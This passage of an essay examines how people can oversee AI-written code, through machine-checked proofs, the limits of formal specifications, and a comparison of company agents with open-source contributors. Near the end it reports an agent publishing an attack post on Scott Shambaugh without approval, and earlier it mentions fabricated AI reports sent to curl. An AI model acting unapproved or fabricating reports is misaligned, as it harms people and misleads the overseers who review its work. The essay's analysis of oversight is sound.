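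People can demand evidence that takes little time to check instead of reading more code. The strongest kind is a machine-checked proof, a mathematical argument about a program, written so that a computer can check every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that AI is well suited to writing such proofs because its errors do no harm. If a step is invalid, the checking program rejects it and the AI has to try again. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

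Proofs that code is correct used to be far too expensive for most software. Tolmach and Klaus mention seL4, an operating system kernel with about 8,700 lines of code. Experts took years to prove that its code does exactly what its specification requires. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* presented proofs for parts of 123 open-source libraries. Claude wrote the proofs in a few weeks, during a project with the company Theorem.

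The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs and watch for crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, whereas a proof can cover all of them. As EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains, Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of each of 239 tests into a mathematical statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude then wrote a proof of each statement, and the small core of the Rocq proof checker verified it.

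A reliable proof checker saves a great deal of human attention. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, puts the length of Claude's proofs at a billion lines, which would take someone almost 32 years to read at one line per second, day and night. With the checker, nobody has to read them, and people can concentrate on the statements that Claude proved and the assumptions behind them.

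They do have to read those. Claude's proofs are about programs that run one task at a time, with a fixed amount of memory, on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux. Most computers use other processors, for which the same source code compiles into different instructions. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, so some of the proofs apply to the patched code. Users of the original library benefit from those proofs only if its maintainers accept the patches.

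People also have to judge whether the proved property is the one that matters. A program can meet the no-crash standard and still do the wrong thing, like the code that logged users' passwords in Braz's experiment. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such problems logic bugs, cases where software breaks the unwritten rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools look for.

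To prove that a program is free of a kind of logic bug, someone first has to write down the unwritten rule the program should follow, and AI tools often get this step wrong. Tolmach and Klaus give an example from mathematics. A researcher gave an AI tool the deliberately false step that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct answer is 45). The tool translated this into a formal statement in which x had to be a whole number. No whole number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. A checker would correctly accept a proof of the formal statement.

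In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, the computer accepted 89.5% of an AI agent's formal statements, but only 60.5% of them meant what they were supposed to mean. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells formal verification, so they gain if customers think experts are still needed. Their examples are still convincing, because a reader can check the one about 3ˣ in a minute.

People make such mistakes too. Symbolic Software (2026) accused Cryspen, a company that makes formally verified cryptography, of publishing a specification that differed from the official standard. It said the error had been there since the first version in August 2024, and nobody noticed because the project had told the checker to accept the relevant proof without checking it. Symbolic Software was in a public dispute with Cryspen at the time. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification*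 acknowledges that verified libraries can have bugs, but says that these have repeatedly turned up in the unverified parts while large verified parts stayed free of them. Cryspen considers manual review and testing essential for both verified and unverified code.

Bugs can also occur in the software that a verified program depends on. Ten AI agents wrote and verified a version of zlib, a widely used compression library, in the proof language Lean. The blog kirancodes describes a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that the program needs to run.

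Even so, proofs have one large advantage over the other responses. Once people have agreed on the right property, AI can prove it again for each new version of the code, and a computer can check the proof. The amount of human work then depends much more on how often the requirements change than on how often the code does. In the workload formula, this would reduce assessment time to almost nothing for some changes. Proofs would not help with other questions that human reviewers often ask, such as whether a project needs a feature.

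### How well the comparison with open source holds

Maintainers are usually unpaid and review work from strangers, which they can refuse. A company controls its agents and can pay its reviewers, which should make oversight easier than it is for maintainers. But the company also has strong reasons to use what its agents produce, which may make that work harder to refuse.

Open source arguably makes the problem look worse than it will be for companies. A company can correct an agent's repeated mistake everywhere at once by changing its instructions, whereas curl cannot retrain the people who send it reports. The company can also log everything the agent does and refuse to review changes without tests. It knows which model wrote the code, so it can learn what that model tends to get wrong. The results so far are not alarming. The company that doubled its output did not see a higher share of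 its changes undone, and the fabricated reports sent to curl gave way to mostly useful ones within about a year.

Agarwal and colleagues reach a compatible conclusion from 3,100 blog posts and forum threads about code review. They theorise that AI can make software better or worse, depending on team members' expertise and how the team organises review. They acknowledge that their sources are people's arguments about review, not observations of it.

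The opposite case is that an open-source project can refuse contributions more easily than a company can refuse its own agents' work. A pull request that nobody reads stays out of curl, and the team could even stop taking vulnerability reports for a month. If a company holds back its agents' work because nobody has read it, the company loses what it is paying for. It will therefore be tempted to merge the work unread, as the company with the output target increasingly did.

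Agents can also do more than propose changes. One published a post attacking Scott Shambaugh of matplotlib without waiting for anyone's approval. When an agent can send messages or change a live system, a reviewer who checks its work the next day can only limit any damage.

Companies may also have less variety among their authors than open-source projects, whose contributors use different tools and make different mistakes. A thousand copies of one model may all make the same mistake, and if the reviewers are copies too, they may all miss it. Outsiders are also less likely to find the mistake, because few of them can read a company's internal software. Andres Freund could trace a slow login to the backdoor in xz because the code was public.

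The experience of open source probably overstates the danger from ordinary bugs. These tend to cause visible failures, so a company can repair them and correct the agent. But open source experience probably understates the danger from rare, serious flaws that cause no visible failure, because a company finds those only if someone examines the right change and recognises the flaw.
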